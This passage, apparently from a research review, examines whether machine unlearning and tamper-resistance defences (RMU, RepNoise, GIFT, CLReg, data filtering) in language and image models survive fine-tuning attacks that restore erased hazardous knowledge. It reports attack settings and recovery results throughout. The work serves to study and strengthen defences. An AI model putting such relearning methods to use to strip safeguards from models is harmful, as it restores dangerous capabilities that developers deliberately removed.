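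Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works best when the new text is related to the old. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) suggest that similar wording matters more than a shared topic. They made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the names with two sets of questions. One set named the authors but asked about other things, such as their birthplaces. The other used the original wording to ask for different authors' names. After fifty steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered none of the unlearned names, even though it contained them, while the second restored them within a few updates.

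This fits the geometric account, because sentences with the same form produced similar internal vectors and gradients, so training on one moved the weights in a direction that also helped the other. Yoon and colleagues suppressed the effect by paraphrasing the harmful data in many ways before unlearning. They also re-examined an earlier benchmark in which relearning had seemed to depend on shared topics, and found that it used more training steps for some data sets than for others. With equal steps, meaningless filler text revived a model's knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

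Other audits support the same conclusion. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored a model's earlier performance by training it on unrelated data. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that much of the knowledge came back without any training when the prompt put more emphasis on the relevant keywords. This is especially direct evidence that the knowledge was still there, because the model can't have relearned the facts if its weights didn't change. Where emphasis failed to bring the knowledge back, the unlearning methods tended to cause wider damage to the model.

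### Erased concepts in image generators

Image generators behave similarly. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities, and measured how often a face detector recognised the erased ones in new portraits. They ran a similar test for unsafe content. Four of their seven methods show the range of results:

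| Method | Erased celebrities, before and after fine-tuning | Unsafe content, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

The fine-tuning data contained no pictures of the erased celebrities, so the model can't have learned their faces from it. Fine-tuning undid almost all of the celebrity erasure achieved by ESD, the method that Pan and colleagues tried to reinforce. UCE, which calculates its changes to the weights with a formula instead of training, was very stable. UCE's stability on unsafe content means less, because the model still produced a lot of such content before fine-tuning.

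Suriyakumar and colleagues use a linear diffusion model to explain why erased concepts return. If the gradients from fine-tuning overlap at all with the directions that represent an erased concept, some of that concept must come back. Where the loss is flat, the weights can move a long way, so even a small overlap can have a large effect.

### Hidden together or damaged one by one

Much of a model's knowledge can survive a collapse in performance. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new ones that overlapped only with the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, then partly returned as training on the new biographies continued, though the model never saw the first set again. After that, recall declined slowly and permanently.

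They reproduced this pattern in a two-layer network. Its inputs share a common component, and the strength of that component, $\alpha$, is roughly the overlap between any two of them. The new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, so the errors on new facts push in a common direction. If $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their internal vectors, the vector $h_a$ of an old fact moves at the rate

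$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old vectors move together. The model now favours the new kind of answer, but the differences between the old facts barely change. Even at the lowest point, the model still ranked most of the correct old answers first within their half of the vocabulary. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shared shift starts to interfere with the new facts, and a layer that rescales the vectors to a fixed length causes training to undo the shift.

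The lasting loss comes from a slower process that changes each fact separately. In a larger, pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing one direction from each weight update. They studied forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning, so their results may not hold for every unlearning method.

Latent separation may still have a similar weakness, because its contrastive loss also pushes every harmful latent in the same direction. That could leave the differences between harmful images intact and add only a shared offset, which an attacker can remove by training.

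### Comparison with a model that never learned

Dorna and colleagues use a model trained without the harmful data as a control for attacks. Comparing it with the unlearned model can distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning only if both get exactly the same fine-tuning. If the unlearned model improves faster, something useful remained after unlearning. If both improve at the same rate, further removal probably won't help, although an attacker may still succeed by teaching the material from scratch. To make learning even slower, a defence has to obstruct training in some other way.

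Deeb and Roger had this control only for the birthdays. For knowledge from pretraining, they would have needed a second model pretrained without the facts. The control takes much less compute for small image classifiers. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared ten classifiers, each trained from scratch without one of the ten classes in a standard set of small pictures, with others that had seen the missing class and then unlearned it.

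They compared the networks in three ways. First, they scored how similar the networks' internal representations of the forgotten class were, from 0 to 1. Second, they froze each network and trained only a new final layer, called a probe, to recognise all ten classes. If the probe recognises the forgotten class well, the frozen network still represents it distinctly. Third, they retrained the networks with five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the passes through the training data (epochs) until the networks recognised 90 per cent of the class's test pictures.

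| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class (%) | Similarity to retrained models | Probe accuracy (%) | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 0.580 | 98.2 | – |
| Trained without the class | 0.00 | 0.800 | 45.1 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SSD | 0.00 | 0.603 | 70.2 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 0.630 | 70.2 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 0.517 | 46.0 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
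| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 0.087 | 74.7 | not reached (0 of 3 runs) |

None of the four unlearning methods produces a network with representations like those of networks retrained without the forgotten class, even though all four look perfect or nearly perfect when judged by accuracy on that class. SCRUB's representations were even less similar to those of the retrained networks than the original network's were. SSD and POUR-D relearned the class sooner than the retrained networks learned it, and kept 77 to 83 per cent accuracy on the other classes, compared with 36 to 58 per cent for the retrained networks.

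The probe recognised 45 per cent of the class's pictures even with the control network, which had never seen that class. This is far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because features learned from other classes also help identify this one. Without this control, SCRUB's 46 per cent would look like leftover knowledge.

SCRUB's quick relearning is misleading in another way. By the time it recognised the forgotten class, its accuracy on every other class was zero, so it was presumably giving the same answer to almost everything. Amnesiac is harder to explain, because it never relearned the class within the test despite its high probe accuracy. Neither similarity nor the probe reliably predicts relearning here, and the distances between weights discussed later have the same problem. Yong and colleagues tested only small classifiers, with three runs per method, so they can't say how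 common these exceptions are in large generative models.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Training a model without the harmful material can be a defence as well as a way to create a control. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 per cent of the main training data. A milder version used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents. The filtered models performed about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects, and filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

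They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. This took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models withstood the attack much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards of that kind had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

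The clearest contrast comes from fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which rapidly undid circuit breaking, a method that redirects a model's internal activations for harmful text, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats at all. Harmless data can revive hidden knowledge, and the filtered models had little of it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, hoping this would protect the model better than filtering alone. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. Latent separation also teaches wrong responses to harmful prompts, but the settings are too different for this result to count directly against it.

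Filtering can't help a developer whose model is already trained. The filtered models could also use hazardous information from a passage in the prompt, where it would appear if the model had a search tool. Circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence tested failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with such passages. The tests measured factual knowledge of biology, where an attacker has many separate facts to teach. An image generator might be harder to protect by filtering, since some kinds of harmful image may take as few examples to teach as a new face does.

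## Do language models resist relearning when harmful representations are moved?

Changing how a language model represents harmful text can slow relearning, but further training has overcome each of the three main methods. RMU replaces harmful representations with one random vector, RepNoise makes them resemble noise, and CLReg pushes them away from clean ones. All three act on hidden representations, whereas latent separation acts on a model's output, so these three come closer to testing whether a model is safer when it represents harmful and clean data differently.

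### One vector for all harmful text

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark consists of 3,668 four-option questions that measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU picks one layer of the model and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_c)-h_0(x_c)\rVert^2$$

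Here $h(x)$ is the layer's vector for a text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is the original model's vector for the same text. The subscripts $f$ and $c$ mark harmful and clean text. The defender draws a random unit vector $u$ before training and keeps it fixed, and $c$ sets the target vector's length. The first term moves every harmful representation to the same point, and the second keeps clean representations where they were.

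If the layer hits its target exactly, it passes on no information about a harmful text, because every harmful text produces the same vector. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what the later layers do with it. They treat the moved vector as $cu$ plus a small error, and find that the model's scores for the next token scatter around

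$$W g(cu)$$

where $g$ stands for the later layers and $W$ for the final step that gives each token a score. This centre is the same whatever the question was. The model has little confidence in any particular token, so it answers with mistakes or gibberish.

RMU cut Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and on the computer-security questions from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Its MMLU score fell by only one point, though the model also lost much of its harmless knowledge of virology and computer security. Linear probes trained on each layer's activations were little more accurate than guessing on the hazardous questions.

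The probes are weaker evidence of removal than they seem. RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers are untouched and may still hold the facts, but a probe can't find them there if information about the question no longer reaches those layers. *The WMDP Benchmark* says that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". An attacker only has to repair three layers, which fits Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining restored much of what RMU had hidden. RMU was meant for a company that keeps its weights private and can repeat the unlearning after any customer fine-tunes the model, so it wasn't designed to withstand such an attack.

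The target determines how much information survives. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant whose target is the original representation plus a random vector, $h_0(x)+c\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were the same for every text, all the differences between harmful texts would survive, and an attacker would only have to undo a shift. A constant target avoids this but is harder to reach. Dang and colleagues found that RMU's training doesn't converge when the harmful representations are longer than $c$, which makes it less effective in the middle and later layers. To fix this, their Adaptive RMU makes the target's length proportional to that of the original vector.

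### Turning representations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed RepNoise for the case in which the attacker has the weights. It minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}-\beta\,L_{\text{harmful}}+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid X)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)$$

The first two terms are gradient ascent with a clean-data term. The third compares the representation $Z$ of a harmful text $X$ with standard Gaussian noise, and the defender applies it layer by layer.

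The reasoning rests on mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ tells us about $B$. A network's output $Y$ depends on its input only through the representations in between, so

$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z)$$

Gradient ascent can reduce the information that reaches the output while leaving plenty in the middle layers, where an attacker can reuse it. If the representation $Z$ were the same random noise for every harmful text, it would contain no information about the text.

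The training procedure doesn't guarantee that representations lose information about harmful texts. Rosati and colleagues replace the KL divergence with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a sample of harmful representations with a sample of noise. A sample can look like noise as a whole even though each vector in it still identifies its text. Suppose a network represents half of the harmful texts as +1 and the other half as −1, and the noise is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two samples match, but you can still tell from a text's representation which half it belongs to.

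Unlike Pan and colleagues, Rosati and colleagues include the attacker's training in their theory. They estimate the probability that fine-tuning gets from the released weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta^*$ that fit the harmful data. The estimate has two factors, and the first is

$$e^{L(\theta_0)-L(\theta^*)}$$

where $L$ is the loss on harmful data. They argue that gradient ascent makes an attack less likely to succeed, but this factor grows when the defender raises the starting loss. With a final loss of 1, raising the starting loss from 2 to 4 increases it from about 2.7 to 20. Any protection would have to come from the second factor, which depends on the gradients along the way and which they simplify heavily. As with latent separation, the case for RepNoise rests on its experiments.

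These are much stronger than the original tests of latent separation. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a model that normally refuses harmful requests, on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier then scored its answers for harmfulness, with higher scores for more harmful ones. The lower learning rate here is $3\times10^{-5}$ and the higher one $8\times10^{-5}$:

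| Starting model | Before attack | 1,000 examples, lower rate | 10,000 examples, lower rate | 1,000 examples, higher rate | 10,000 examples, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra training in refusals | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
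| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Without the noise term, the same loss withstood only the weakest attack. The treated model was almost as capable as before, scoring 0.45 on MMLU compared with 0.46 before treatment.

The network with random weights starts with no harmful knowledge, yet its score reached 0.86 after training on 10,000 examples, while RepNoise stayed at 0.12. Rosati and colleagues attribute the random network's score to mimicry of the training text and don't consider the network a useful control. Even so, missing information can't explain the gap, because no model could start with less information than a random one. RepNoise must also obstruct training on harmful text. It doesn't obstruct training in general, because the treated model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

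The protection depends on changing the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze layers 0 to 10 while applying RepNoise, the attacked model was as harmful as an undefended one. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. However, freezing only the last layer let the harmfulness score rise to 0.67 under one attack, although freezing a block that appears to include that layer gave 0.13. Results may vary a good deal from run to run. If changing the early layers is essential, a defence that changes only the final layers is unlikely to last.

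Rosati and colleagues also trained probes to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. The probes were less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and attacking the model did not make them more accurate. This supports the claim that RepNoise removes some information, but the probes tested only whether harmful questions could be recognised, not whether the model still knew the answers.

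RepNoise worked against kinds of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the defence, as long as the examples came from the same data set. After an attack with violent examples, for instance, the harmfulness score was at most 0.14, against up to 0.75 without the defence. Harmful questions from a different data set could break it, and a defence trained on question answering did not carry over to toxic writing. Higher learning rates and more data also defeated it. Even harmless training may weaken it. After fine-tuning on one of the harmless writing tasks, a small attack raised the score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the same attack without that step.

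An attacker can use all of these options. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that defences built into a model before release may share a limit when attackers adapt to them.

### The same idea in an image generator

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, adapted RepNoise to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their training alternates between two steps. One trains the whole noise-predicting network on safe images in the ordinary way. The other changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and minimises

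$$-L_{\text{harmful}}+\beta\sum_j \mathrm{MSE}(z_j,\epsilon_j)$$

where $z_j$ stands for the activations of layer $j$ on harmful data, $\epsilon_j$ is random noise with the same mean and variance, and MSE is the mean squared difference.

This probably doesn't turn the activations into noise. The training draws new noise each time, and the network can't predict it, so its best response is to aim for the average. For an activation $z$ and noise with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference is

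$$(z-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

which is smallest when $z=\mu$. If a layer's activations are 1 and 3, their mean is 2, and the loss pulls both towards 2. GIFT therefore seems to flatten harmful activations, which removes information in much the same way as RMU's constant target.

Abdalla and colleagues compared GIFT with ESD and with IMMA, an earlier defence that simulates the attack during training. In one test they fine-tuned each model on 20 pictures in the style of Van Gogh and asked for a cat in that style. The ESD model had relearned the style by step 100. GIFT blocked relearning completely until about step 600. After that, the model produced pictures that looked like the training examples but didn't show the cat, so it had memorised some pictures without regaining the ability to paint new subjects in the style. The researchers saw the same overall pattern across ten artists.

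The results for explicit images were stronger. GIFT still produced noisy or failed images at step 2,500, the longest attack shown, whereas explicit content quickly returned with ESD. GIFT also resisted low-rank adaptation, even though its training doesn't simulate any particular attack.

GIFT harmed safe images much less than IMMA did. On safe objects, its images scored close to the undefended model's for matching the prompt and resembling reference photographs. But GIFT also gave weaker protection than IMMA. When Abdalla and colleagues tried to teach the models 26 protected objects, GIFT's scores generally fell between IMMA's and the undefended model's. They also warn that GIFT may degrade safe images that look similar to harmful ones. They don't use FID, so it is hard to compare this damage with the damage from latent separation.

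Training for a thousand more steps on a harmless prompt, such as a barn and mountains, improved the model's safe images and also made it more resistant to explicit ones. Abdalla and colleagues do not explain why. ESD, by contrast, became less safe when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless images.

These attacks were long but used few pictures. Abdalla and colleagues split one set of 40 explicit images between defence and attack. Small training sets encourage memorisation, and an attacker with thousands of varied pictures might train a GIFT model to do more than copy them. Each GIFT model also protects against only one concept, while a developer would need to block many.

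### Pushing harmful text away from clean text

Tang and Khanna developed CLReg, which is the closest counterpart to latent separation in language models. It adds a contrastive term to an existing unlearning method:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{clean}}+\gamma L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda L_{\text{CL}}$$

Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ is whatever loss the existing method uses to remove harmful data.

The contrastive term needs positive pairs, which are texts that should have similar representations. For TOFU, a language model writes five paraphrases of each harmful question in advance, and each training step pairs the question, called the anchor, with one of them. The method then applies dropout to both, which sets a random share of each vector's entries to zero, usually about a tenth. If there are no paraphrases, the method pairs the text with itself, using two different dropout masks. Clean examples serve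 as negatives, with 32 for each anchor.

Let $a_i$ be the representation of an anchor, $p_i$ that of its paraphrase and $n_j$ that of a clean example, all scaled to length 1 so that their dot products are cosines. The loss uses an average, written with angle brackets, over every pairing of an anchor with a clean example:

$$L_{\text{CL}}=-2\tau\,\Big\langle \ln\sigma\big((a_i\cdot p_i-a_i\cdot n_j)/\tau\big)\Big\rangle_{i,j}$$

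The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the clean examples most similar to the anchor. The loss falls when a harmful question becomes more similar to its own paraphrase than to clean text. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so this loss has a lower limit, unlike the one Pan and colleagues used.

CLReg requires removing less information than RMU. Each harmful question has to stay close to its paraphrase, but nothing in the formula pulls different harmful questions together, so the representation can keep everything that distinguishes one harmful fact from another. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that CLReg doesn't remove knowledge on its own and describe it as a way to make another method's removal more effective.

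Their one-step argument shows why similarity to clean data should fall. With a single clean example, a gradient step moves the anchor by $k(p-n)$, where $k$ is a small positive number. Its dot product with the clean example then changes by

$$k(p-n)\cdot n=k(p\cdot n-1)$$

Two different vectors of length 1 have a dot product below 1, so the change is negative.

The proof does not account for the change in the anchor's length. Take an anchor at $(1,0)$, a paraphrase at $(0,1)$ and a clean example at $(0.8,0.6)$. With $k=0.1$, the anchor moves to $(0.92,0.04)$, and its dot product with the clean example falls from 0.80 to 0.76. But the anchor is now shorter, and when it is scaled back to length 1, its cosine similarity with the clean example rises to about 0.825. The cosine can rise only if the anchor starts more similar to the clean example than to its own paraphrase, which should be uncommon.

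With many clean examples, the anchor moves away from their weighted average, $\bar n$. The average gives more weight to the clean examples that most resemble the anchor. The dot product with $\bar n$ falls only if

$$\cos(p,\bar n)<\lVert\bar n\rVert$$

The average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, so this condition can fail. Two clean examples at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, weighted equally, have an average of length 0.71. If the paraphrase points exactly between them, its cosine with the average is 1, and the step moves the anchor closer to the clean data. Failure is therefore most likely where a harmful example lies in the middle of the clean ones, which is where separation would be most useful. Tang and Khanna found that the condition held in 94 per cent of training updates (16,660 of 17,728). On average, the cosine was 0.34 and the length was 0.56.

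The argument applies to a single step taken directly on the representations. In practice, training changes weights that clean and harmful text share, so the clean representations can move too.

### Separation before unlearning

Tang and Khanna measured entanglement directly, which Pan and colleagues did not do. Their score divides the spread within each group by the distance of the group centres from the overall centre:

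$$E=\frac{S_c+S_f}{\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2}$$

$S_c$ and $S_f$ are the average squared distances of clean and harmful representations from their own centres, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_f$, and $\mu$ is the centre of all the data. Moving the groups apart lowers the score only if their spread doesn't grow as fast.

Adding CLReg to SimNPO, an unlearning method that treats the harmful answers as ones a user has rejected, reduced entanglement from 17.2 to 5.6 on TOFU with a three-billion-weight Llama model. Adding it to NPO, the method that SimNPO simplifies, reduced entanglement only from 25.1 to 18.0. Even at 5.6, the spread within the groups is several times larger than the separation between them, so the groups are separated only relative to how they were without CLReg.

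CLReg also improved unlearning, but an extra loss might help for reasons unrelated to separation. Tang and Khanna therefore ran a two-stage experiment. The first stage trained the model for five passes through the data with only the clean-data loss and CLReg. The second removed CLReg and ran an ordinary unlearning method for ten passes. As a control, they ran the same method alone for 15 passes. Their overall score combines forgetting with usefulness, and higher is better:

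| Method | 10 passes | 15 passes | Separation first, then 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

Extra training explains about half of SimNPO's gain but little of NPO's. The remaining gain suggests that a model unlearns more easily if its harmful and clean representations are further apart beforehand.

However, the first stage also cut extraction strength (ES) from 0.890 to 0.434, although it contained no loss that directly rewards forgetting. Model utility fell only from 0.666 to 0.637. The second stage therefore started with a model that was already much less able to recite the harmful answers. Some of that drop in ES may have been ordinary forgetting during training on clean data. A run with five passes of the clean-data loss alone, followed by the same unlearning, would have shown how much CLReg contributed. The experiment also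 measures how well the model unlearns, and Tang and Khanna report no relearning attack on the two-stage models.

### A very short relearning test

They did attack models that had trained with CLReg and an unlearning method at the same time. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 40 of the 400 harmful examples, four at a time, for 64 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. At eight points from step 0 to step 64, Tang and Khanna recorded $p_t$, the probability that the model gave to the correct harmful answers. They converted it into the share of the lost ground that the attack had recovered:

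$$y_t=\frac{p_t-p_0}{p_{\text{original}}-p_0}$$

A value of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery. The area under this curve, scaled so that immediate full recovery would give about 1, was:

| Unlearning method | Without CLReg | With CLReg |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO (mean of three runs) | 0.329 | 0.228 |
| GradDiff | 0.383 | 0.130 |
| NPO | 0.068 | 0.077 |

Within 32 steps, models unlearned with SimNPO alone recovered 53 per cent of what they had lost. Adding CLReg reduced their recovery area by 0.101 on average, with a reduction in all three runs. The improvement was larger for GradDiff, which is gradient ascent with a clean-data term. Models unlearned with NPO hardly relearned during the test, so CLReg had little to improve.

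The area weights the first few steps heavily, because the measurements came after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and each interval counts equally. The first eight steps make up four sevenths of the score, while the second half of the attack makes up one seventh. A defence that delays relearning by a few steps can therefore score well even if it makes no difference by the end, which is close to what happened. Tang and Khanna report that the curves with and without CLReg came together within 64 steps, and they conclude that CLReg slows relearning but doesn't prevent it.

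Few attackers would stop after so little training. The model saw each of the 40 examples about six times, for a total of 256. Ten passes of SimNPO took under three minutes on one H100 GPU, so the attack probably took well under a minute. Rosati and colleagues used up to 10,000 different examples against RepNoise, and O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks of 10,000 steps on their filtered models. An attacker facing CLReg could also use all 400 examples or raise the learning rate.

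The test also doesn't show how much of the recovery was relearning. Tang and Khanna measured recovery on all 400 examples, including the 40 used in the attack. They didn't run the same attack on a model that had never seen the invented authors, although TOFU makes such a model easy to obtain. TOFU's invented facts are also probably easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, as Deeb and Roger's audit suggests. Tang and Khanna also applied CLReg to hazardous computer security knowledge, where it lowered SimNPO's accuracy from 28.9 to 26.0 per cent, but they report no relearning attack on those models.

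If separation itself provided the protection, one might expect stronger separation pressure to provide more of it. Tang and Khanna varied the weight $\lambda$ of the contrastive term for SimNPO, using one run for each setting:

| Weight of CLReg ($\lambda$) | Recovery area | Overall unlearning score | Coherence of answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.688 | 0.868 |
| 0.3 | 0.212 | 0.766 | 0.887 |
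| 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.785 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.780 | 0.481 |

The weakest setting gave the most resistance to relearning. It also kept the answers as coherent as before, so gibberish doesn't explain the benefit. Stronger settings made the answers less coherent without adding protection.

More thorough unlearning could explain the slower recovery. In the main experiments on a model of the same size, adding CLReg lowered SimNPO's ES from 0.111 to 0.064, which Chen and colleagues also report for a model trained without the data to be forgotten. If less of the original knowledge remained, an attacker would have had less to revive. Separation would then help the defender unlearn, but the distance itself would not obstruct the attacker. This would also fit the linear example of forgetting, in which clean features do not affect how fast an attacker learns from harmful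 data alone.

The comparison between methods also counts against distance as the explanation. NPO without CLReg had the highest entanglement of the models tested at this size, yet it recovered least. Its low recovery calls for caution because NPO had also forgotten less to begin with. In the main experiments, it still gave the harmful answers an average probability of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for SimNPO. But SimNPO with CLReg had less than a quarter of NPO's entanglement and a recovery area more than three times as large, so a defender couldn't have used entanglement to predict which of the two would relearn faster.

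## Does it matter how far a model moves, or which parts move?

The distance between harmful and clean representations was a poor guide to which language models would relearn. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) instead looked at the distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning, and proposed that the farther the weights move, the better the model resists relearning. Research from 2026 suggests that where a model changes matters more than how much, and that the most durable changes are in parts of the network that later training hardly affects. The researchers don't agree on which parts those are, and none of their methods fully stops an attacker who has harmful data.

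### Distance between weights

Siddiqui and colleagues used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch as a control. In the main experiment, a classifier unlearned 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The pictures had to be unusual because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it has seen that particular picture. After unlearning, accuracy on the 500 pictures was about 50 per cent, roughly the same as for the control, which had never seen them. They then fine-tuned both classifiers on clean data alone. With several unlearning methods, the unlearned classifier's accuracy on the 500 pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent, while the control's stayed at about 50.

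The methods that failed worst, including circuit breaking, which changes a model's internal representations, had barely moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods to move the weights further. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on clean data. Another trains on clean data while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than the older methods, but the most resistant classifiers were also the least accurate on new pictures.

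Siddiqui and colleagues found that ordinary training on clean data, with no penalty on the weights, didn't make the classifier forget the pictures at all, so harmful abilities don't necessarily fade while a defender trains on something else. They also predict that any method that acts only on outputs or representations will struggle against relearning. That prediction covers latent separation, though they didn't test it.

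Distance alone can't be what protects a model, though. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight, $a$, and then by another, $b$. With $a=b=1$ the output equals the input, and the same is true with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, although the second network is 9 units away from the first. A small training step changes the product $ab$ in proportion to

$$a^2+b^2$$

which is 2 for the first network and 100 for the second. The distant network therefore learns about fifty times faster at the same small learning rate. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses changes of this kind, which leave a network's function intact, to show that relearning speed can vary while the information in the model stays the same. This is also a problem for the reasoning behind RepNoise, since removing information from a representation doesn't guarantee slow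 relearning.

Chen and colleagues made a more realistic counterexample by adding random noise to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The noise moved the weights almost as far as their own unlearning method did, but it only lowered the model's score on hazardous computer security questions from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent. Fine-tuning on clean data afterwards didn't raise the score, which made the model look very robust even though it had almost nothing to relearn.

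### Weights that clean training doesn't reach

Chen and colleagues argue that an unlearning method should change weights that matter for harmful data and spare those that matter for clean data. In a linear layer, each output $z_i$ is a sum of inputs $x_j$ multiplied by weights $W_{ij}$. The gradient for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j$$

If $x_j$ is zero for every clean text, the weight's gradient is zero, so fine-tuning on clean text leaves the weight where the defender set it. Harmful text makes $x_j$ nonzero, which gives an attacker a gradient that can undo the defender's change.

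Their score, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), measures how well an unlearning update follows this rule. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the average size of input $j$ on harmful and clean text. The importance of a weight for each kind of data is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $D$ for the squared change in every weight, the score is

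$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The input to the first has size 3 on harmful text and 1 on clean text, and the input to the second has the reverse. Then $F$ is about $(3,\,0.33)$ and $R$ is about $(0.33,\,3)$. Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of 0.88, and changing both equally gives 0. FRAG doesn't measure how far the model has moved. Making either change a hundred times larger leaves the score the same, because a cosine depends only on direction.

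To compare the two predictors, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 30 unlearned Llama models on harmful and clean TOFU data together. They calculated the rank correlation between each predictor and the rise in extraction strength (ES), where −1 means that a higher score always went with less relearning. The correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for weight distance. Without the models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

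The last comparison is doubtful. Recalculating the correlations from the individual models' scores, which Chen and colleagues also publish, reproduces −0.10 for distance but gives only about −0.3 for FRAG, too far from the published figure for rounding to explain. FRAG is also poor at comparing methods that change nearly every weight, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. They tested four such methods, including RMU, which steers harmful representations towards one random vector. RMU had the highest average FRAG of the four on both sizes of model, yet it allowed the most relearning under the combined attack.

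The argument about gradients is more useful than the score, because it implies that any separation of harmful from clean activations should protect a model better against benign fine-tuning than against attack. The attacks on the three-billion-weight Llama model fit this prediction. Each lasted for one pass through its data, and the figures are averages over three sizes of harmful set:

| Model | ES before | After clean data | After harmful data | After both | Weight distance | Model utility before |
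|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the harmful data | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 5.0 | 0.658 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 | 1.5 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 | 1.5 | 0.664 |
| Selective pruning | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.431 | 0.443 | 191.9 | 0.589 |
| FRP | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 | 182.2 | 0.499 |

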